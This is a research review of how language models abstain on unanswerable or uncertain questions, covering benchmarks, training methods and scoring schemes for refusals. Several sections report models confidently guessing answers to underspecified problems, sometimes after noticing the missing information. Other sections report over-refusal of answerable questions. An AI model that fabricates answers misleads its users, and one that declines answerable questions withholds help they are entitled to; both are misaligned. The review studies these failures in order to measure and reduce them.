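*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final sentence. One of these questions was how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, with no length given for the ladder. The reasoning model s1.1 wrote several times that the length was missing, tried lengths of 5, 6 and 3√2 metres, and then chose one of the multiple-choice options.

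The main comparison sets two reasoning models beside the ordinary models from which their developers made them.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning version) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning version) | 43% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure, a 24% fall in abstention, is the average of these two drops in percentage points. Relative to their starting rates, the models properly abstained about a third less often, while their accuracy rose by three to five points. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found a similar pattern across six pairs of models, some of them newer, with a wider gap between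 answering well and abstaining well in the reasoning versions.

This comparison is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the developers of both reasoning models in the table fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models. This fine-tuning may have passed on a tendency to always finish with an answer. Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training.

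| Tülu 3 after each stage | 8B: declined | 8B: accuracy | 70B: declined | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Training on human preferences | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning lowered abstention by one or two points here. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that checkable rewards harm abstention, but a change that small might not recur in another run. Abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

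Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. It declined 63% of unanswerable science questions at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which pairs images with instructions for a robot, raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less. However, thinking had no consistent effect in the Minecraft test once models had retrieved passages.

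Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a long system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to query confused questions. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, without many more over-refusals. But the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix what they call a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty.

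### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They applied reinforcement learning to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%. The models had only a weak tendency to refuse before training, and training mostly removed it.

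The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In one, for instance, it deleted the fact that a list of consecutive integers starts at 1. The model being trained earned a reward only for answering "I don't know" to these problems and for answering the others correctly. The accuracy figures below are unweighted averages of the published results on five maths tests.

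| | Unanswerable word problems refused: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Maths accuracy: standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

This trade-off looks worthwhile for three of the models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up refusing far more often than it had before any of this training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost about as much accuracy as those three, but its refusals barely improved. It began to refuse reliably only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

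Larger shares cost more. With half the problems unanswerable, accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The reward suggests one reason. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and q the chance that the model gets it right if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)q, so refusing pays when:

q < u / (1 − u)

If a model can't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, u is the share of unanswerable problems in training. When that share is 10%, refusing is the better choice only on problems that the model would solve less than 11% of the time. At 50%, it is better on every problem that the model isn't certain to solve. Real models can partly tell the two apart, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which presumably distinguished them well, lost little accuracy even at 50%. Some of the other models' loss may also come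 from training on half as many solvable problems.

Shi and colleagues report that the training also increased refusals of unanswerable factual questions. With the 10% mixture, the share of unanswerable SelfAware questions (such as where all aliens are located) that Qwen2.5-7B refused rose from 1% to 94%. But they tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that refused everything outside mathematics would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the model could tell which factual questions to refuse.

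### Models that notice the flaw and carry on

The model may not need retraining. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same kind of altered maths problem. R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems and invented an answer to 28%. Its most common failure, on the other 55%, was to keep reasoning until it reached its length limit, which wasted time but didn't mislead anyone.

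When the researchers interrupted this endless reasoning and asked for an answer, the models could abstain properly in more than half of cases. A probe on the hidden state could also distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, with over 80% accuracy for most models by the end of the reasoning. These results suggest that the models were not fundamentally unable to abstain. At least in mathematics, they often had the information they needed to do so but didn't use it.

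Liu and colleagues used the probe to check the model's hidden state after each stretch of reasoning. If the problem looked unanswerable, their system inserted an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to say "I don't know" if anything was missing. It then cut the reasoning short.

| | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
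| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 2.5 points, or seven questions out of 284. The models also became better at explaining what was wrong with a problem, so they weren't just saying "I don't know" at random. However, the probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of problems from the same dataset as this test, and may partly have learned to recognise o3-mini's style of editing.

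The method did less well in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning*, which tested it on Qwen3-4B with a prompt that already told the model to stop as soon as it found information missing. Abstention accuracy was 79.2% with the probe and 79.4% without it, and the version with the probe declined a third of the answerable questions. The method was a rival to the paper's own, but the result suggests that a firm prompt can provide much of what the probe adds.

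### Rewarding a model for stopping

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* starts from the observation that models tend to notice missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The researchers designed a reward called SURE that penalises whatever comes afterwards:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the penalty is zero. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, it scores 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92.

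The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mix of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. On average, the models' refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points, their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Most of the improvement in abstention probably came from including unanswerable questions in training, because a reward for correctness alone also raised abstention, and it lowered accuracy by only 2 points. On the AbstentionBench questions, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained more with that plain reward than with SURE. In the subjective and false-premise categories, they declined 73% of unanswerable questions with the plain reward and 61% with SURE, up from 46% before training. But accuracy on the answerable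 questions in those categories fell from 64% to 56% with the plain reward and rose to 66% with SURE. SURE's higher accuracy therefore came partly from abstaining less.

On school maths, the three smaller models' accuracy was 92% to 95% partway through SURE training and 72% to 76% at the end. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two sets of figures may come from different questions, but if they don't, the loss in maths was far larger than the average loss of 3 points.

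### Whether the conflict is avoidable

*AbstentionOPSD* shows how this drawback grows in Qwen3-4B. The method gives the model a two-sentence prompt that permits abstention, then trains the same model to behave that way without the prompt. The researchers did this with large sets of problems and with the payphone question alone.

| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answerable questions declined |
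|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| With the prompt, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

The prompt raised abstention by 28 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it another 11 points, to the level reached with the payphone question, lowered accuracy by another 3 points. Even so, that version properly abstained about 158 more times than the original model and gave only 12 fewer correct answers. When the researchers instead trained on the payphone question with the missing rate restored, abstention didn't improve, so the gain depended on the information being missing.

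These studies show that much of the damage to refusals is avoidable. A reasoning model can decline many more flawed questions while losing a few points of accuracy, and sometimes less. None of the studies shows that a model can achieve the last part of this improvement without losing accuracy, and the evidence comes almost entirely from small open models.

### Questions that this model can't answer

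Most of these studies use questions that nobody could answer as written, whereas *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) deals with well-posed questions that a particular model may get wrong. A model can discover that a payphone rate is missing by reading the question carefully, but it can't work out from the wording of "What does PGGB stand for?" whether its own answer is false. Wagner's results also suggest that training on one kind of question doesn't necessarily improve how a model handles the other.

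*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a study closer to the PGGB kind, adds a reward for "I don't know" to the usual reward for correct answers. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Some rewards that teach models to decline unanswerable questions also discourage them from admitting ignorance. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that says "I don't know" to an unanswerable question earns 0.3, or 1 if it also names the missing information. If the question is answerable, the model loses a point for saying "I don't know" but gets no penalty for a wrong answer. A model that recognises a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer therefore gets a higher reward for guessing.

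## The argument for judging confidence, robustness and faithfulness together

Training that teaches a model to decline one kind of question can leave it no better, or even worse, at declining another. Zhou and colleagues met a similar difficulty with retrieved documents. They concluded that researchers should assess a system by "jointly considering the model's confidence, robustness, and context faithfulness". They state this in one sentence, and the reasons for it appear in different parts of the paper. Put in order, the argument runs:

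1. The same refusal can come from ignorance, from distraction by irrelevant documents, or from failing to use a good document.
2. No single score separates these causes.
3. Each cause needs a different repair.
4. So anyone who wants to understand or improve a system should measure all three properties.

### Three systems with the same refusal rate

Suppose three systems each face 100 questions. The search finds a document with the answer for 50 questions and only irrelevant documents for the other 50. Each system answers 70 questions correctly and refuses the other 30.

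The uninformed system refuses 30 questions whose answers are in neither its memory nor its documents. The distracted system could answer its 30 questions from memory but refuses them when given irrelevant documents. The third system does not use its documents and refuses 30 questions whose answers are in the prompt but not in its memory.

| | Uninformed | Distracted | Ignores documents |
|---|---|---|---|
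| Coverage | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refused questions it can answer without documents | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Known questions answered despite irrelevant documents | 20 of 20 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Unknown questions answered from a useful document | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The two systems have identical coverage, risk and accuracy. The test with irrelevant documents (the denoising rate) identifies the system that gets distracted, and the test with useful documents (the context-use rate) identifies the one that ignores documents. Refusal precision is less helpful. If its labels depend only on memory, the system that ignores documents gets a perfect score, because it didn't know any of those 30 answers.

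To tell whether the documents distracted a model or the model didn't know the answer, a live system can only ask again without the documents and check how confident the model is. This works only if the model's confidence is reliable.

### How well the premises hold up

The experiments with irrelevant documents and refusal training produced all three kinds of refusal, so the first premise is fairly well supported, but the list of causes is incomplete. A model may also refuse because its prompt restricts it to the documents or because the question has no answer. Wagner found that ordinary confidence barely detects unanswerable questions.

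As evidence for the second premise, Zhou and colleagues compare calibration with refusal quality. In all three of their document settings, the best-calibrated version of Qwen never refused. In the setting with one useful document, the version with the highest refusal F1 had the worst calibration of the six. These results show only that neither score can replace the other, and the premise is a stronger claim.

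Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Divide-Then-Align*. They sorted training questions into four groups, according to whether the answer was in the model's memory, the retrieved documents, both or neither. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer the right reply for each group, and repeated the training with one group left out or with labels based on only one of these sources. Their abstention F1 counts an abstention as correct only if neither source has the answer.

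| Training data | Overall accuracy | Denoising | Context use | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 64.1 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 63.3 |
| Labels from documents only | 58.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 64.1 |
| Labels from memory only | 45.8 | 39.3 | 23.1 | 58.0 |
| Without "both have the answer" | 57.0 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 57.5 |
| Without "only memory has it" | 61.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 64.9 |
| Without "only documents have it" | 58.6 | 72.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 |
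| Without "neither has it" | 48.2 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 0.0 |

A developer looking only at abstention F1 would have judged labels based only on documents slightly better than the full method. But these labels lowered the model's denoising rate by 25 points and its context use by 11. The five-point drop in overall accuracy would have shown the developer that something was wrong, but not what.

The same table gives the third premise mixed support. Leaving out the examples that only memory could answer cut the denoising rate by 21 points, and leaving out the examples that neither source could answer ended abstention altogether, so those two abilities seem to need their own training examples. But context use fell by 7 points without the examples that only documents could answer, and by 8 or 9 when either of the other two answerable kinds was left out. The examples that seem most relevant to context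 use therefore weren't clearly the most important for it.

Confidence can also be corrected separately. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to keep their stated confidence calibrated when the retrieved documents are irrelevant or contradict one another.

### Whether one measure of usefulness would do

Users mostly don't care why a system refused. The three invented systems give the same 70 correct answers and no wrong ones, so a score that rewards correct answers and penalises errors would rate them equally. That equal rating would be correct for those 100 questions.

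The trouble starts when conditions change. Suppose the search engine gets better or worse, the systems keep the rates in the first table, and the questions affected are typical of the rest. The number of correct answers becomes:

| Questions for which the search finds the answer | Uninformed | Distracted | Ignores documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 40 | 28 | 70 |
| 50 of 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
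| 80 of 100 | 88 | 88 | 70 |

The system that ignores documents is the better choice only if the search engine is poor. We can predict this from the separate rates, but not from the tied score of 70. A single measure of usefulness is therefore enough for choosing between finished systems under fixed conditions, but not for repairing a system or using it in a different setting.

A single score also has to give abstention a value. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed training for accuracy and selecting afterwards, point out that accuracy minus hallucination rate values an abstention midway between a correct answer and a wrong one. That may suit some users, but a researcher who adopts the score applies the same weighting to all of them.

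Some researchers don't want to reward every correct answer. *Divide-Then-Align* ranks "I don't know" above the correct answer in its training data when neither the model's own knowledge nor the retrieved passages support an answer, to discourage unfounded guesses. A lucky guess is poor evidence that the next answer will be right, but it would satisfy the user as much as a supported answer, so a usefulness score on a single question would be the same for both.

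### Properties that affect one another

Confidence, robustness and faithfulness aren't independent, because the documents a model receives change its confidence. Zhou and colleagues measured calibration using how often a model's sampled answers agreed. Qwen's Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.078 with one useful document and nine irrelevant ones to 0.150 with five of each. Llama's improved over the same change, from 0.026 to 0.010. A calibration score from one mix of documents may therefore be a poor guide to calibration with another mix or another model.

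Scores for robustness and context faithfulness also depend on how readily a model abstains. Both count a refusal as a failure, so a more cautious model will tend to score lower on each. Sun and colleagues started with a model already trained to handle noisy documents. Teaching it to abstain lowered its denoising rate from 76.3% to 68.9% and its context use from 61.7% to 52.8%. Some of that drop may be a real loss of skill, but some could be caution.

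This is a good objection to treating the three properties as independently adjustable, but a weaker one to measuring them together, because detecting an interaction requires measuring both properties involved. A practical approach is to ask the system the same questions without documents, with irrelevant documents and with useful ones, and to report confidence, wrong answers and refusals for each condition. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately would also show how much of a low denoising rate comes from caution.

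### When the documents are false

If a document contradicts a fact the model has correctly learned, the model can't both keep its own answer and adopt the document's. Suppose a test has 100 such questions and scores robustness by how often the model keeps its answer, and faithfulness by how often it adopts the document's. The two scores can't add up to more than 100, and a model that only reports the conflict each time gets zero on both, although that may be the best reply.

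The measures in these two studies mostly avoid this problem. No question counts towards both rates, because denoising covers questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge and context use covers questions that it can't. Zhou and colleagues' unhelpful documents were irrelevant rather than false, so their results don't show what a model should do when a document contradicts what it knows. Testing that would require a fourth measurement, with a rule for settling such conflicts that suits the model's intended use.

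That measurement should be separate from confidence. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, argue that a single confidence score can't distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence that contradicts a strong memory. Their method estimates the support from the evidence and from the model's memory separately, then calculates how far they conflict. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, illustrates the risk of merging conflict and confidence into one score. Two of its methods set confidence to zero whenever they abstained because of a conflict, which improved the ranking of answers in some tests and worsened it in others. On average, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.451 for one method and 0.452 for the other, no better than the 0.451 for the model's raw confidence.

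### Small models and short questions

Zhou and colleagues' main results come from models of about 7 billion parameters answering short factual questions, and most of the results in *Divide-Then-Align* have the same limits. *RefusalBench* included much stronger models and also found that no single score adequately described their abilities. On its single-document questions, none of the leading models scored above 80% on both answering and refusing.

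Claude Sonnet 4, however, had both the best refusal accuracy on those questions and the lowest calibration error, 0.286. The split between good refusals and good calibration that Zhou and colleagues saw among versions of Qwen may therefore not be typical of stronger models. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 68.5% of the time at its highest level of confidence, so its refusal accuracy would have been a poor guide to whether its confidence could be trusted.

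*RefusalBench* also asks models to answer only from the documents, so it can't test whether they fall back on a correct memory. It supports measuring confidence and refusal separately for stronger models, but does not settle the question of robustness. A longer answer can be right about one fact and unsupported on the next, so counting replies as correct, wrong or refused is too coarse.

### Trust-Score

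Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, address longer answers by scoring individual claims and their citations. Their Trust-Score, which Trust-Align aims to improve, is the plain average of three F1 scores:

Trust-Score = (F1_GR + F1_AC + F1_GC) / 3

- **Grounded refusals (F1_GR)** averages two F1 scores, one for identifying questions that the documents can't answer and one for identifying those they can.
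- **Answer correctness (F1_AC)** measures how many of the expected claims the reply contains, counting only claims that the documents support. If a full answer has four facts and the documents contain two, a reply with those two gets full marks. Precision averages this over the questions the model answered, and recall averages it over the questions it should have answered.
- **Grounded citations (F1_GC)** measures whether the cited documents support the model's statements and whether each citation is relevant.

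The refusal component, F1_GR, penalizes a system that refuses everything. On ASQA, a set of long-answer questions, the documents can't answer 338 of 948 questions. Refusing all 948 gives an ordinary refusal F1 of 52.6, but F1_GR is 26.3 because the F1 for answerable questions is zero. The resulting Trust-Score is 8.8.

Song and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on ASQA using two methods. One puts two example answers in the prompt. The other has the model answer from memory and adds citations afterwards.

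| | Examples in the prompt | Citations added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1.48% | 77.53% |
| Answer correctness | 3.01 | 32.98 |
| Grounded refusals | 28.58 | 53.31 |
| Grounded citations | 86.50 | 28.01 |
| Trust-Score | 39.36 | 38.10 |

The system with the higher Trust-Score answered about 14 of the 948 questions. Because Trust-Score averages three components, the system's excellent citations made up for its near-total failure to answer. A harmonic mean of the same components would have been 7.9 for that system and 35.4 for the other. Song and colleagues publish the components and the share of questions answered beside the total, so a careful reader can spot this problem, which a leaderboard showing only the total would hide.

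Trust-Score also leaves out confidence, and it counts an answer from memory as an error when the documents don't support it. That is reasonable for the systems Song and colleagues restrict it to, which should rely entirely on documents. Under rules that allow answers from memory, it would lower the scores of robust models. In *Divide-Then-Align*, the search failed for 4,630 of 11,108 TriviaQA questions, and a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters knew the answers to 1,978 of these. Answering any of those 1,978 correctly from memory raises the denoising rate, but F1_GR counts it as a missed refusal.

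### Other ways of combining scores

*RefusalBench* calculates its Calibrated Refusal Score as the plain average of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy, so the score does not measure calibration, despite its name. With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.7% on answers and 73.0% on refusals, for a combined score of 65.3%.

With several documents, Amazon's Nova Premier scored 68.0% on answers and 27.9% on refusals, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.4% and 47.4%. Nova Premier has the higher average, 48.0% against 44.9%, because its high answer score offsets its low refusal score, even though it answered more than half of the questions it should have refused.

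*RefusalBench* also multiplies the F1 for detecting a defect by the share of correct refusals that name the right defect. Multiplying makes it harder for a high score on one skill to offset a low score on the other, but the ranking of models still depends on the formula. With several documents, Claude Opus 4 scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 on this measure (50.3% to 49.1%) but lower on refusal accuracy (45.9% to 47.4%).

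Shin and colleagues combine answer F1 and abstention F1 in a harmonic mean. A model that never abstains scores zero, because its abstention F1 is zero. The score can still miss a loss of robustness, since it doesn't include the denoising and context-use rates. For *Divide-Then-Align*, the formula gives 63.9 for the full method and 59.4 when labels come from documents only. The 25-point fall in denoising appears as a drop of less than five points in the combined score.

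A profile, which reports each score separately, avoids these problems but doesn't rank systems. Someone still has to decide how much a point of robustness is worth against a point of context use, probably the person deploying the system, who knows how often the search fails. If a table must combine the scores into an average, it is useful to report the lowest score as well. A system scoring 70, 70 and 70 has the same average as one scoring 98, 98 and 14, but their lowest scores are 70 and 14.

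Combining signals inside a system has a similar drawback, since Wagner's merged score doesn't show why the system abstained in each case. On Qwen2.5-14B, only the two-threshold method could meet both error limits with the required statistical confidence.

### Building the parts separately

Zhang and colleagues would train a model only to answer, leave abstention to a separate confidence check, and measure the two abilities separately. This differs from the joint assessment that Zhou and colleagues favor, but both groups reject a single score and want to know whether an improvement came from better answers or better refusals. In their remedy for over-refusal, Zhou and colleagues also move part of the decision about whether to answer outside the model.

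Even the results of training for accuracy support a joint assessment. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination of model and dataset, but for Llama the model's own confidence signals often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the trained model held up better. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 configurations, so the gain in accuracy usually outweighed any loss in the confidence signals. A developer who builds the parts separately still has to test them together, because training one can damage the other.

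The two views differ on whether a model should learn to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested only questions without documents, and *Divide-Then-Align* gives some evidence against their approach when documents are present. It added a P(True) threshold to a Llama 3 8B model trained to answer from documents. With the threshold, the model abstained on 61.9% of the questions that neither source could answer, and 42.6% of its abstentions were correct. Training the same model to abstain raised these figures to 67.9% and 61.8%, and its denoising and context-use rates were also higher. But P(True) was a fairly weak selector in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so a probe fitted to answers given with both useful and irrelevant documents might close the gap.

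## How to score an abstention

Measuring confidence, robustness and faithfulness separately helps explain why a system abstains. Whether it abstains too often depends on how much an abstention is worth compared with a correct answer and a wrong one, so a test that allows abstention has to assign a score to each of these outcomes.

### The penalty sets the threshold

A common scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues analysed the same scheme as a training reward, and their rule also applies to tests. A model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t = L / (1 + L). Kalai and colleagues credit this use of error penalties to C. K. Chow's 1970 work.

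| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if more likely to be right than (t) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

For an unfamiliar acronym, a penalty of 1/3 might be reasonable. For the capacity limit of a lift, even 9 looks low, since a model with a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong would still score better on average by answering than by abstaining.

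A test can produce the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of punishing errors. A correct answer then earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t restores the original scores of 1, 0 and −L, so the two schemes rank systems in the same order. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

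However, the same results can look very different on the two scales. At t = 0.9, a system that never answers scores 0.9 on the reward scale and 0 on the penalty scale. A lead of 0.06 on the penalty scale is only 0.006 on the reward scale, which a reader could dismiss as noise.

### How the penalty changes a ranking

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The last three columns show how those results score under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

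| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | 9 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −13.5 | −51 |
| A system that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini leads by two points, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The scores are equal when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. A system that never answers outscores o4-mini when L is above 0.32 and the newer model when L is above about 0.85, so it outscores both at L = 1.

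Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got 16.0% correct for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. When they told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%, which reversed the order. GPT-5-mini could answer slightly more of the questions, but its abstentions had lowered its accuracy in the first run.

GPT-5-mini was mostly right to abstain. Without the instruction, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. With the instruction, it answered 98.5%, but if its answers to the original 36.8% stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

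### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy alone sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 0, so it favours any guess over an abstention. The usual training reward for reasoning models does the same. In OpenAI's example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point by guessing "September 10", while abstaining earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct, while an abstention always scores zero. The proof assumes that the answer key accepts something other than an abstention, so it doesn't cover tests in which "unknown" is the correct answer. For example, one test of social bias includes a description of a Christian and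 a Muslim running from an explosion, followed by a question about who probably planted the bomb.

Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect gaps in what models know, without which the incentive would matter little. A model learns from patterns, and no pattern connects a person to a birthday. They prove that, in an idealised setting, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should have a rate of false answers at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach it to abstain on such questions, but a test that scores only accuracy penalises a developer for doing so.

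In mid-2025, the researchers examined ten influential tests, most of them from two popular leaderboards. Nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know", including the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users out of 10. It is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains errors or hallucinations, so even there a plausible guess may score higher than an abstention.

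Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model can have a perfect calibration score while giving its users only false answers. This would happen if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence.

OpenAI concludes that adding more hallucination tests will do little while the main tests reward guessing. The survey shows that the main tests do reward guessing, but it is weaker evidence that developers respond by building models that guess. OpenAI itself released a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower on accuracy than its predecessor, which shows that developers can resist the incentive.

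### Stating the scoring in the prompt

If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses freely may be one that would guess even if it knew the penalty, or it may be answering as if there were none. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the prompt how the test scores errors and abstentions. Developers could add such a statement to existing tests without writing new questions.

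They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They also ran each model with the self-agreement check described at the start, in which the model answers twice and the system abstains if the answers disagree. The arrow in the table shows the effect of adding the check. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores for the models without the check at the two highest penalties.

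| | Scoring not stated, L = 0 | Scoring not stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 3 | Stated, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
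| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the check raises every score whether or not the prompt states the scoring rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reward it.

Stating the scoring in the prompt has a larger effect on how fairly the test treats cautious models. Judging from the published scores, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, which cut GPT-5's lead from 12 points to 4.

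Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the prompt forbade abstention, so the model used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain of one or two points there comes from better answers and doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They did adjust to the penalty, but not enough. GPT-5's ordinary replies would have scored about −3.5 at a penalty of 9, and stating the rule raised its score to −1.34. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose much less, from about −1.8 to −1.50, which was the lowest of the four even though it had scored highest when errors carried no penalty.

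An open rubric tests whether a model can apply a threshold it is given, but Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure a model should be. Inferring from the question that one about a lift calls for more caution than one about an acronym is a separate ability, and a test of it would have to leave the stakes unstated.

### Whether models follow the stated threshold

Moon tested whether open models obey such a rule, using 12 versions of four small model families (3 to 8 billion parameters). The models answered 500 trivia questions, with the scoring stated in the prompt in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Half the prompts also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain".

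| Average share of questions on which the models abstained | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
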